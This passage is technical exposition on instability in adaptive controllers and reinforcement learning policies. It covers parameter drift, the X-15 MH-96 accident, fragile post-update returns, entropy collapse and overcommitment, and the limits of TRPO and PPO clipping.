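*Parameter projection* confines the estimates to a region that the engineer believes contains the true values. If the controller in the worked example must keep b at or above 0.5, the same error of 0.15 gives a k of at most 1.3 and a factor of −0.1, which is stable. But if the true plant lies outside the region, the estimates can never reach it, and a region wide enough to avoid this problem may contain models that lead to an unstable loop. This happened in Tsakalis's simulation, where the controller with a fixed region burst at the start of each strong-signal period.

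He then used a second estimator to shrink the region by ruling out parameters inconsistent with the measurements. This kept the bursts small after the first cycle, and the tracking error still went to zero once the disturbance stopped. The method needs more computation and a reliable bound on the disturbance at every moment, including start-up. If the bound is wrong, the constraints may contradict each other, and the estimator then has to restart. When the run began with a strong signal and produced no large early burst, the estimator had less information, and the final region was much larger.

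With *leakage*, each update also pulls the parameters slightly toward fixed reference values. Strong enough leakage prevents bursts, but it biases the estimates unless the reference values describe the plant well. Hovd and Bitmead therefore apply the pull only in directions about which the data contain no information. In the worked example, the pull would be along (1, 1), so it would not change the estimate of a − b. This method stopped the drift in their simulations without the usual bias. The estimates can still pass close to an uncontrollable model during start-up, so Hovd and Bitmead suggest adding projection where this is a serious concern.

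The simplest remedy is to stop adapting once the controller works. With k frozen at 1 and b = 1, the loop in the example remains stable as long as a stays between 0 and 2. A standard least-squares estimator that weights all past data equally nearly stops adapting on its own, because each new measurement changes the estimate less. But neither approach can follow a changing plant, so engineers who need to do that discount old data, which brings the drift back. In one example, Hovd and Bitmead multiplied the weight of old data by 0.998 at each sample, so data 500 samples old had 37% of their original weight. After 3,000 quiet samples, the informative data from start-up would have about 0.25% of their original weight.

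The dead zone and the shrinking region also fail when the plant changes. If the true parameters move from (1.2, 1) to (1.7, 1.5) while u = −y, the closed-loop factor stays at 0.2 and the data show no change. The error appears only when the signals change, and Tsakalis proved that a burst can follow in this way even without a disturbance.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket aircraft, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised the feedback gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset level. This oscillation gave the system its own test signal. The system did not estimate a model of the aircraft and needed no accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics beforehand. It flew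 65 times and gave the pilot nearly the same response in thin and dense air.

The flights also showed that the gain changer could respond to pilot commands and stray signals as if they were oscillation, lowering the gain at bad moments. At other times the gain rose above the critical value, and electrical saturation and play in the mechanism then led to diverging motions.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal aerospace accident of a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the start of the accident to the motor of a wing-tip experiment, not to the adaptive system. The motor began arcing at about 90,000 feet, one minute after launch, and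 the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. NASA (2015) explains that the experiment's probe had flown at lower altitudes without incident and that nobody had tested it for the thin air higher up.

Adams reported computer and instrument malfunctions, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Meanwhile the aircraft slowly yawed off its heading. Its main attitude display had two modes, and Adams probably responded to one as if it were the other. Ground controllers had signs of trouble but kept telling him that the flight looked good. They last told him this 36 seconds before he reported a spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted the mission.

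The adaptive system contributed to the accident only at the end. The aircraft left the spin after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up, which Barshi and colleagues attribute to the loads from this oscillation. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams should have switched it off when he changed to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation.

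Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the adaptive controller a larger role in the crash. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive, while with a modern adaptive controller it survived the same fault. However, the 80% loss was their assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The results support the view that the MH-96 handled a damaged aircraft poorly, but they are weak evidence that a better controller would have saved this flight, given the faulty instruments and the decisions people made.

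NASA added a simple adaptive gain to a fixed controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The gain rises when the tracking error is excessive and falls when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013 engineers tested it on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. Describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method, could predict an oscillation. NASA quotes Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, as warning that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

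### What carries over to neural policies

The MH-96 generated oscillation to measure its own gain, whereas bursting starts when signals are too quiet. Bursting is the closer parallel to what can happen with a trained neural policy. In the worked example, a and b cannot be estimated separately because u always equals −y. Similarly, a policy that has stopped exploring and almost always takes the same action in a given state gives the critic little evidence about other actions, so the critic's estimates for those actions can drift while the return stays high. Random variation in the actions provides some of that evidence, as a probing signal would, but it also makes control less precise.

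A replay buffer that overwrites its oldest steps has an effect similar to discounting old data. If the buffer holds 20,000 time steps and the robot records 20 a second, 17 minutes of steady walking will replace every fall and every recovery from a stumble, even if there were hundreds of them early in training.

The mathematics applies less well to neural networks. Persistent excitation requires variation in every direction of the parameter space, and each sample adds at most one direction. For a critic with 100,000 weights and a single output, every window would need at least 100,000 samples, and even that would not be enough if some changes to the weights leave the output the same. Checking which states and actions the data cover is more useful. Parameter projection is also hard to apply because it requires bounds on the parameters. Someone who knows a motor can say that b lies between 0.5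 and 2, but nobody knows such bounds for an individual weight in a neural network.

Recovery is also less certain for a neural policy. The two-parameter estimator needs only a few steps of unstable operation to identify the true plant, because growing oscillations provide the data it lacks. A neural policy may need thousands of steps, and its failures may provide little useful data, as when the puck on Avtges and colleagues' soft robot got stuck in a corner.

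## How one update can ruin behaviour and the data that follow

Bursting builds up slowly as the estimates drift, but a neural policy can go wrong in a single update. Each update changes all the policy's weights and can alter its actions in states that the training batch did not contain. The new policy may walk normally for several seconds and then fall. Training can also fail without a fall, when a series of updates makes the policy repeat a mediocre behaviour so consistently that its data no longer contain better behaviour.

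### Gaits that one update can tip over

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studies the *return landscape*, which maps a policy's parameters to the return the policy earns. The simulators and policies were deterministic and every run started from the same state, so returns could differ only because the parameters differed.

One study saved 600 policies from training runs of PPO and two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and SAC, taking ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs per algorithm. It applied 1,000 alternative single updates to each policy, each from a different batch of data, and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 time steps. This gave 1,000 samples of each saved policy's *post-update return*, the return it obtains after one more training update.

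They summarised the bad outcomes in a *left-tail probability*:

LTP = P(0 ≤ R < ½ × mode(R))

R is the return after an update, and its mode is its most common value. The mode is a better reference than the mean because a few disastrous updates pull the mean down. Many policies had a left-tail probability above zero. For the worst, it was roughly 10%, meaning that about one update in ten would have cut the return to less than half its usual value.

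Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how reliably they performed after an update. Of two such policies for a simulated one-legged hopper, one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while the other hopped upright and stayed reliable.

To see what happens in a failure, Rahn and colleagues chose TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero and compared two runs from each. One run came from an update that left the return within 10% of the mean, the other from an update that pushed it below half the mode. In nearly every pair, the two robots collected reward at almost the same rate until one suddenly misstepped. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. The half-cheetah, a simulated runner whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

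These measurements assume that the updated policy stays in control for all 1,000 steps. On the A1 robot, a policy damaged by a bad update would have chosen only one action before the next update changed it. The left-tail probability matters more for PPO, which uses the same policy to collect a whole batch. It also matters when an engineer stops training and freezes the policy from the last update.

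### Why small changes grow

In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting states grows by a factor of about e^(λt) over t steps, until it is as large as the system allows. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ is the growth rate in the direction in which differences grow fastest. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for trained policies in simulation. On a two-legged walking task, policies trained with the algorithm Dreamer V3 had a λ of about 0.16 per step, which is enough for a difference of 0.0001 to grow to 1 in about 57 steps. The exponent was zero when the controller did nothing, so the sensitivity came from the trained policies. SAC and TD3 also produced chaotic motion on the walking and running tasks, but not on simple ones such as balancing a pole.

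A change in the policy's parameters also sends the robot along a slightly different path, and the same growth applies. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on how much the expected performance J can change when the parameters move from θ to θ′:

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C × ‖θ′ − θ‖^p,  with p = −ln γ / λ

The bound applies when λ is greater than −ln γ, which makes p less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.16, p is about 0.06. Making the update 1,000 times smaller then lowers the bound by only about a third, whereas on a smooth landscape the bound would fall 1,000-fold. In the worst case, J has no gradient and a plot of it shows new jumps at every magnification, so the landscape is called *fractal*.

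They also describe a test in which an engineer adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the parameters, measures the variance of J, and repeats this for several values of σ. On a plot of log variance against log σ, a slope near 2 indicates a smooth landscape, and a clearly smaller slope indicates a rough one. A single pendulum had a slope of 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated p at 0.43. The hopper's landscape was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and very jagged at γ = 0.99. These policies had random weights, so the plots don't show how rough the landscape is around a trained gait.

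The theorem also assumes that episodes never end. If they end and the physics is smooth, J has a gradient, but it may be so steep that it predicts the effect of only extremely small updates. Independently of the theorem, *Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted reward surfaces for 27 popular environments and found cliffs, or steep drops in reward, along the policy gradient direction in many of them.

Stronger discounting makes the landscape smoother, but for λ = 0.16 the discount factor γ would have to be below about 0.85. A reward 20 steps ahead would then count for only 4% of its value, and the controller would hardly plan for a fall one second away.

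Random actions also smooth the landscape, because training averages over many nearby actions. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) showed that this works only within a range of noise levels. With too little noise the landscape stays rough, and with too much the averaging can erase a narrow peak where the best policy lies. Training failed at both extremes on a task where the hopper had to stand. The landscape therefore becomes rougher when a policy becomes less random during training.

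Chaos explains how a small change in the actions grows, but updates also change actions more often than they need to, an effect called *policy churn*. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that played Atari games by choosing the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves. One update, computed from as few as 32 recorded steps, changed that top choice in about 10% of all states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that such a change would take 1,000 updates. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the choices after the agent's performance had stopped changing.

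The churn continued when Schaul and colleagues froze the data or gave the network fixed targets, but it dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They think the most likely cause is noisy updates to a deep network, in which a correction for one state also affects other states. Churn can also be useful, because agents in many of the games could learn without deliberate random actions as long as churn kept changing their behaviour.

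The spillover also occurs with continuous actions, where there is no top choice to switch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) found clear churn in PPO on simulated robots. Adding a churn penalty to PPO's training objective raised the return in most tasks.

### Committing to the nearer goal

*The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) uses a small two-dimensional world in which an agent can reach one of two goals. The nearer goal gives a reward of 1, and the other, about twice as far away, gives 10. Each step subtracts 0.01, so the farther goal is clearly the better choice.

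The experiment trained an agent with REINFORCE, using 800 randomly chosen *step sizes*, the numbers that multiply the gradient in each update. Each update used 50 episodes, and a run could last for 2,000 updates. Step sizes below the best one made learning slower, but most runs still found a near-optimal policy. Above it, the time needed rose quickly and more of the runs never found one. Because the best step size was close to those at which learning often failed, an engineer who is unsure should choose a smaller one.

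Jordan and colleagues tested whether large steps overshot and made the policy worse by recording the return and the policy entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. Both successful and failed runs had drops in return, and runs recovered from them if the entropy stayed high. The failed runs had low entropy and stayed on a plateau. Larger steps made the entropy fall faster, and the policy became nearly deterministic before it had learned to reach the better goal. A few runs succeeded even though their entropy fell early, which can happen if the policy settles on the better goal first.

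Suppose the agent still reaches the better goal in 10% of its episodes. The probability that a batch of 50 episodes misses that goal is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, so nearly every update includes some evidence for the better goal. If the rate drops to 0.1%, the probability of missing it rises to 0.999^50, or 95%. Almost every update then uses data from only the nearer goal, which provides no evidence for correcting the policy. At that rate, the agent needs 1,000 episodes on average to reach the better goal once, which takes more than five and a half hours for a robot with 20-second episodes.

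In principle the policy can still escape. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that when the policy only chooses among fixed actions, with no sequence of states, the policy gradient eventually settles on the best action at any constant step size. But the proof applies only in the limit of infinitely long training. If an agent succeeded on average once in 100,000 episodes, it would have a 37% chance of never reaching the better goal within the number of episodes allowed in Jordan and colleagues' experiment.

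PPO showed the same sharp drop in performance in the two-dimensional world. On the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the action noise also shrank as the step size rose above its best value. At very large step sizes, the noise grew again while the return fell, which probably means training diverged. Overcommitment doesn't explain every failure. Neural policies sometimes failed at small step sizes too, especially with continuous actions. Jordan and colleagues suspect that a bell curve, which has only one peak, can't represent a policy that might head for either goal.

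### Learning one skill at a time

Overcommitment can occur with a single task, but when a network has to learn several skills, progress on one can also suppress another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces the resulting plateaus to two conditions that occur together: improving one skill damages another through shared weights, and an agent that is bad at a skill collects little useful data about it. Training on data from the current policy meets the second condition.

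Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly. Because the two situations share one parameter, J₁ changes during training at the rate

dJ₁/dt = 2 J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same equation with the subscripts swapped. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₁ falls at 0.006. The stronger skill improves and the weaker one gets worse. Once J₂ has reached 1, nothing holds J₁ back, but by then it may have fallen to 0.01. It then improves at a rate of only 0.0002, compared with 0.125 if it had been at 0.5.

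In supervised learning this plateau disappears, although the skills still share the parameter. A label gives the correct action even if the learner would rarely choose it, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to try the action first. In the example, this requirement multiplies the gradient for J₁ by another factor of J₁, so learning is 100 times slower when J₁ is 0.01.

Schaul and colleagues removed the very flat plateaus either by giving each situation its own network or by collecting data with random actions. With eight skills instead of two, the agent passed through more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer than the last. The researchers expected the same in larger problems but did not show it. A robot that practises on both flat ground and stairs, for example, could become good at one while its attempts at the other got worse.

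### What to log

The average return is not enough to diagnose any of these problems. An engineer should also record the policy entropy, the worst episodes and, if a simulator is available, the spread of post-update returns. The usual signs are:

| What to log | Fragile gait | Overcommitment |
|---|---|---|
| Return during training | Sudden drops from a good level | Long plateau below what the task allows |
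| Policy entropy | May look normal | Falls early and stays low |
| Post-update returns | Long tail of low values | Probably a narrow range |
| Worst episodes | Like good episodes until a misstep | Much like the average episode |

The narrow range in the last column is an inference, because Jordan and colleagues didn't measure returns after an update. A nearly deterministic policy usually changes little in one update, so its return should change little too.

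With continuous actions, the usual entropy formula can give negative values, so zero has no special meaning. For a bell curve with standard deviation 0.05, it gives −1.6. Jordan and colleagues logged the logarithm of the standard deviation for the Ant. For actions confined to a fixed range, they divided the range into 1,000 bins and calculated the entropy from the probability of each bin. TD3's policy is deterministic and its training noise has a fixed size, so logging entropy is uninformative for TD3.

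A policy that has found a good solution should become less random, so low entropy alone isn't a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains language-model agents to do research, treats a sustained fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. However, a policy that has reached the best possible return also meets both conditions. To check for a collapse on a robot, an engineer can resume training from an earlier checkpoint with more action noise and see whether the policy finds a better behaviour. If the return falls while the entropy stays high, the network may have lost its ability to learn, which needs a different remedy.

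Measuring post-update returns in full is too slow on hardware. At 20 steps a second, 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps take almost 14 hours for a single policy. A smaller sample is faster but can miss rare failures. Thirty sampled updates have a 96% chance of including at least one bad one if the left-tail probability is 10%, but only a 26% chance if it is 1%.

For a task with several parts, the log should contain the return on each part. Schaul and colleagues also recommend looking at individual runs, because plateaus occur at different times in different runs and averaging hides them. If training a separate network for each part on the same data removes the plateau, interference was probably the cause.

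### Rejecting updates with bad tails

A training program can test whether each update makes the policy more fragile before accepting it. Rahn and colleagues had reason to think that training could reach safer parameters. When they blended the weights of two policies from the same training run, the return almost never collapsed at any point between the two, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. When the policies came from different runs, the return often fell very low between them.

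Their procedure starts from a trained policy and computes an ordinary TD3 update. It then takes three more steps:

1. It samples post-update returns for both the current policy and the proposed one, by running further trial updates of each in the simulator.
2. It averages the worst 10% of the returns in each sample.
3. It accepts the proposed policy if its average is no more than a set tolerance below the current one. Otherwise it restores the networks and the replay buffer.

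The test uses the average of the worst 10%, which also reflects the level of performance. It doesn't use the left-tail probability directly because that is zero for a policy that always performs badly.

After 40 updates, this procedure had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had from the same starting policies. This is good evidence that an engineer can make a finished policy more robust in simulation, but weak evidence about a whole training run, which may include a million updates.

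The method also requires a lot of simulation. If each estimate uses 100 runs of 1,000 steps, testing 40 updates takes at least four million simulated steps, four times as many as the original TD3 training. On a real robot, the test would cause the falls it is meant to prevent. It would not stop overcommitment either, because a policy that reaches the nearer goal every time does well even in its worst 10% of runs and would pass the test.

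*SHAPO* (2026) has a similar aim but doesn't simulate every candidate. It looks for the small change to the policy that would lower estimated performance most, calculates the gradient at that changed policy, and applies it to the original policy. This favours policies that still perform well after small changes. The method relies on the performance estimate being accurate near the current policy, whereas Rahn and colleagues measure the returns.

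### Penalising extreme return distributions

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to avoid the cost of testing updates by changing the critic. An ordinary critic predicts the average return, but theirs predicts a whole distribution of returns, Z. PPO weights each action by its *advantage* A, an estimate of how much better the action was than the critic expected. They reduced the advantage if the predicted distribution had an extreme shape:

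A ← A − w × Kurt(Z)

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. Kurt(Z) is the kurtosis, which is large when much of the variation comes from rare, extreme returns. A second version penalised skewness, which measures whether one tail is longer than the other.

They trained each method with ten random seeds on four simulated robots and compared the standard deviation of the post-update returns, where a smaller number means that updates change the return less:

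| Robot | PPO | Rejecting updates | New critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

In Walker2D, the kurtosis penalty cut the spread by 75% with a comparable return. The penalty was essential there because the new critic alone made the spread much larger. But in HalfCheetah, the penalty widened the spread by 56%, and every alternative did worse than plain PPO.

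Jabs and colleagues attribute this to the critic. In HalfCheetah, the critic's values after an update correlated fairly well with the returns (0.74), so they argue that PPO needed no correction there, while in Walker2D the correlation was only 0.20. But four robots are too few to establish the pattern, and the other two don't fit it neatly. Ant and Hopper had almost the same correlation, about 0.5, yet the penalty reduced the spread by 27% in one and 75% in the other.

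It is also unclear why the penalty works. In the published formula, the penalty depends on the state but not the action, so it acts like a baseline and shouldn't change the average policy gradient. The benefit may come from the way PPO limits its updates and reuses each batch, but the experiments don't test this. The skewness formula has another problem. Skewness is negative when the long tail contains bad outcomes, so subtracting it raises the advantage in states with a risk of rare disasters.

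An engineer could still try the kurtosis penalty in simulation, since it needs no extra test runs during training. They should measure the spread with and without it on their own robot before adopting it, because the HalfCheetah result shows that the penalty can make a policy more fragile.

### Keeping the policy varied

A remedy for overcommitment must preserve the agent's chance of trying something better. Limiting how far each update moves the policy isn't enough. Jordan and colleagues point out that favouring any better-than-average action improves the policy, so a series of safe improvements can still end at the nearer goal.

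The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for varied actions. It can prevent a complete loss of entropy, but nobody knows how to set its size reliably in advance. A small bonus may not be enough, and a large one makes the controller act more randomly at the expense of the task. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that many policy gradient algorithms reduce entropy as a side effect. They instead adjusted the updates to control entropy throughout training, and their language models reached better final performance and remained easier to train on new tasks.

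*Long-MDR* waits until it detects a collapse, then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. It waits because early training already includes plenty of exploration, and a bonus at that stage can interfere with learning from new successes.

Both methods come from work on language models, where a strange action wastes some computing time. In a robot, the extra variation can damage the motors, so it is better to restore lost variety in a simulator. Without a simulator, starting some episodes close to the better goal can supply the missing data with less random movement.

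## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

Testing updates and rejecting the bad ones takes a great deal of simulation. A precaution that needs less simulation is to keep each new policy close to the one that collected the data, so that the data still describe the situations the new policy will meet. Theory gives a limit on how far apart the two policies can be, but it is far stricter than any limit engineers use. The two best-known algorithms, TRPO and PPO, keep the policies close without the theoretical guarantee.

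### What old data can predict

Suppose policy π has collected a batch of data and an update proposes a new policy π̃. The difference between their returns follows an exact formula, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

J(π̃) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E [ A_π(s, a) ],  with s drawn from d^π̃ and a drawn from π̃(·|s)

J is the expected discounted return. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, compared with following π from the start. The distribution d^π̃ gives later states less weight, according to the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

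The training program can't evaluate this formula, because it has no states from d^π̃ until the new policy has run. It uses the old policy's states instead:

L(π̃) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E [ ρ × A_π(s, a) ],  with s drawn from d^π and a drawn from π(·|s)

Here ρ is the *probability ratio* π̃(a|s)/π(a|s). If the new policy takes a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, that action counts double. L therefore corrects for the change in actions but not for the change in states. If a longer stride brings a robot into postures that the old gait never produced, L contains no information about what the new policy does there.

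The size of this error depends on how often the policies disagree. Suppose they choose different actions with probability α at each step. L values a first disagreement correctly, because the advantage describes one deviation followed by a return to π. It leaves out the effect of a second disagreement, which happens in a state that the first one led to. The probability of two or more disagreements within 100 steps is 0.5% if α is 0.1%, and 26% if α is 1%.

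### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted to improve a policy using an imperfect critic. A *greedy* update, which switches to the action the critic rates highest in every state, can lower the return by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and e is the critic's largest error. With γ = 0.99 that is 198 times the error, so an error of 0.5% of the highest possible return could lower the return by 99% of that maximum.

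Their algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes the greedy policy π′ into the old one:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

The controller follows π′ with probability α and the old policy π otherwise. The *policy advantage* 𝔸 is the average advantage of the actions that π′ would take in the states that π visits. If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough α always improves the return. Kakade and Langford rescale returns to lie between 0 and the highest reward R, and on that scale α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R).

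With R = 1, 𝔸 = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, α is 0.00025. A robot that acts 20 times a second would take an action from the new policy about once every 200 seconds, and the guaranteed gain would be 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, a controller can stop collecting the data it needs even when each update is small. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, an agent moves between two states and initially spends 20% of its time in one of them, j. As it learns to collect reward by staying in the other state, it visits j less often and gets less of the data it needs to improve there. Its share of time in j falls to about one in ten million, and its average reward barely changes for a long time. They calculated this for infinitely small learning steps, so no limit on step size would have prevented it. Their algorithm therefore also starts episodes from a wide range of states, which is easy in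 a simulator but seldom possible on a robot.

### A guarantee that runs out below 1%

Mixtures of policies are awkward to store and run. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies that choose their actions at random:

J(π̃) ≥ L(π̃) − 4γ A_max α² / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. α is now the *total variation distance* between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities, taken in the state where that sum is largest. An α of 1% means that at most 1% of the probability has moved between actions in any state.

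Suppose γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1. At best, an update moves probability from actions with an advantage of −1 to actions with an advantage of +1 in every state, so L predicts a gain of 2α per step, or 200α over the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. The penalty is 39,600 α².

| Change in action probabilities (α) | Largest gain that L can predict | Penalty | Guaranteed change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
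| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.96 | −1.96 |
| 7% | 14 | 194 | −180 |

Above about 0.5%, the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement even for the best imaginable update. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies the gain and the penalty by the same factor. A negative number in the last column means only that the theorem can't rule out harm from the update.

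The positive numbers also hold only if the program knows every advantage exactly. Schulman and colleagues left out estimation error for simplicity, but a real critic always has some. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that engineers use large neural networks, while the standard guarantees hold only for tables of values or something close to them. It proposes algorithms that restore such guarantees for other kinds of function.

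### TRPO's constraint

Schulman and colleagues pointed out that the penalty in their theorem would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises L under a fixed limit on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) over the old policy's actions, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The limit δ was 0.01 in all their experiments.

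The KL divergence between two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². If the policy draws a joint's target angle with σ = 0.05 radians, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the mean move by up to 0.007 radians, or 0.4 degrees. If σ has shrunk to 0.005, the same limit allows only 0.0007 radians. A fixed KL limit therefore allows smaller physical changes as a policy becomes less random.

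A divergence of 0.01 permits a total variation distance of up to 7%, as the last row of the table shows. TRPO also limits only the average divergence over the visited states, since a separate limit for each state would be impractical. If the policy stays the same in 99% of those states, the divergence in the other 1% can be as large as 1. The mean target angle in these rare states could then move by 0.07 radians, ten times as far as it would at a divergence of 0.01. The rare states may include those in which a robot is catching itself after a stumble.

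The evidence for TRPO is therefore mainly experimental. In tests averaged over five runs per method, it learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A method that used a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit did well on the easier tasks, but its hopper and walker never moved forward. On a pole-balancing task small enough to test a limit on the largest divergence, TRPO learned somewhat more slowly with that limit than with one on the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that limiting the average divergence bounds how much return one update can lose, by an amount that depends on δ, but this bound does not guarantee that the update improves the policy.

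### PPO's clipping

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for something simpler that could also make several passes over each batch. Without a limit, repeated passes often led to destructively large updates. Their algorithm, PPO, works as follows:

1. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, often in several simulators at once.
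2. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action.
3. It passes over the batch several times in small portions, called minibatches, and changes the policy after each one.
4. It discards the batch, and the new policy collects the next.

In step 3, the program maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

where c is the *clip range*, for example 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

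In the earlier joint example, the policy drew a target angle of 0.95 radians from a distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose this action had an advantage of +2. At first ρ is 1, and the gradient raises the mean. When the mean reaches 0.910, ρ is 1.2. At 0.920, ρ is 1.38, so ρA is 2.75 but the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 while ρ is above 1.2, so this sample contributes no gradient in that range.

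If the advantage had been −2, the two terms at ρ = 1.38 would be −2.75 and −2.4. The minimum would be the unclipped term, −2.75, so the gradient would push the probability of the bad action back down. Clipping therefore ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would raise the objective.

### What clipping leaves open

Clipping sets a sample's gradient to zero, but all samples share the network's weights, so an update for one posture can still change the ratio for another. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) cites observed ratios above 4 and proves that a ratio outside the range can move further out. The first step on a minibatch can also overshoot the limit, because clipping has no effect until the ratio has crossed it. Adam, the usual optimiser, adds momentum from earlier gradients, so the weights keep moving even when the current gradient is zero.

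In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) measured the ratios of new to old action probabilities while training a simulated four-legged robot with clipping. With a clip range of 0.1, the ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest was about 4.5 and the smallest about 0.007, so the updates had made at least one recorded action more than 100 times less likely. This clip range gave the best return, and the learning rate was already falling during training. With more passes over each batch, the ratios grew without bound.

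The objective also contains only the states and actions in the batch. If the robot walked without stumbling while it collected the data, no term depends on how the policy responds to a stumble, and the update can change that response by any amount. The policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured in game-playing agents shows that such spillover is a real possibility. A total variation bound would require the ratios to stay within limits for every action in every state. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, although a KL penalty defines one implicitly. It adds that an idealised form of clipping has an improvement guarantee under a different theory, mirror learning.

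A fixed clip range also restricts increases in probability more for rare actions than for common ones. *BandPO* (2026) makes this point about language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any controller that chooses among discrete actions. With c = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without its ratio reaching the limit, while an action with a probability of 0.001 loses its gradient at 0.0012. At that pace, the rare action takes 26 batches to reach 0.1, provided that every batch contains it. Rare draws from a bell curve also reach the limit sooner. A draw three standard deviations from the mean reaches it after the mean has moved 0.003 radians, compared with 0.010 for the draw in the example. Clipping can therefore slow recovery from overcommitment when the better behaviour has already become rare.

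In language-model training, engineers often supplement clipping with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting version. When Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, removed this penalty from several standard algorithms, most of the runs collapsed partway through, even with clipping. They attribute the collapse to samples with a negative advantage and a large ratio, where the clip does not apply and a few bad samples can dominate the gradient. Either a KL penalty relative to the previous policy or a cap on the ratio for those samples prevented the collapse. Clipping still mattered, although it affected only about 1% of the ratios. But Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, trained stably without a KL penalty by using each batch for a single update, which suggests that much of the instability comes from reusing data.

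### Choosing the settings

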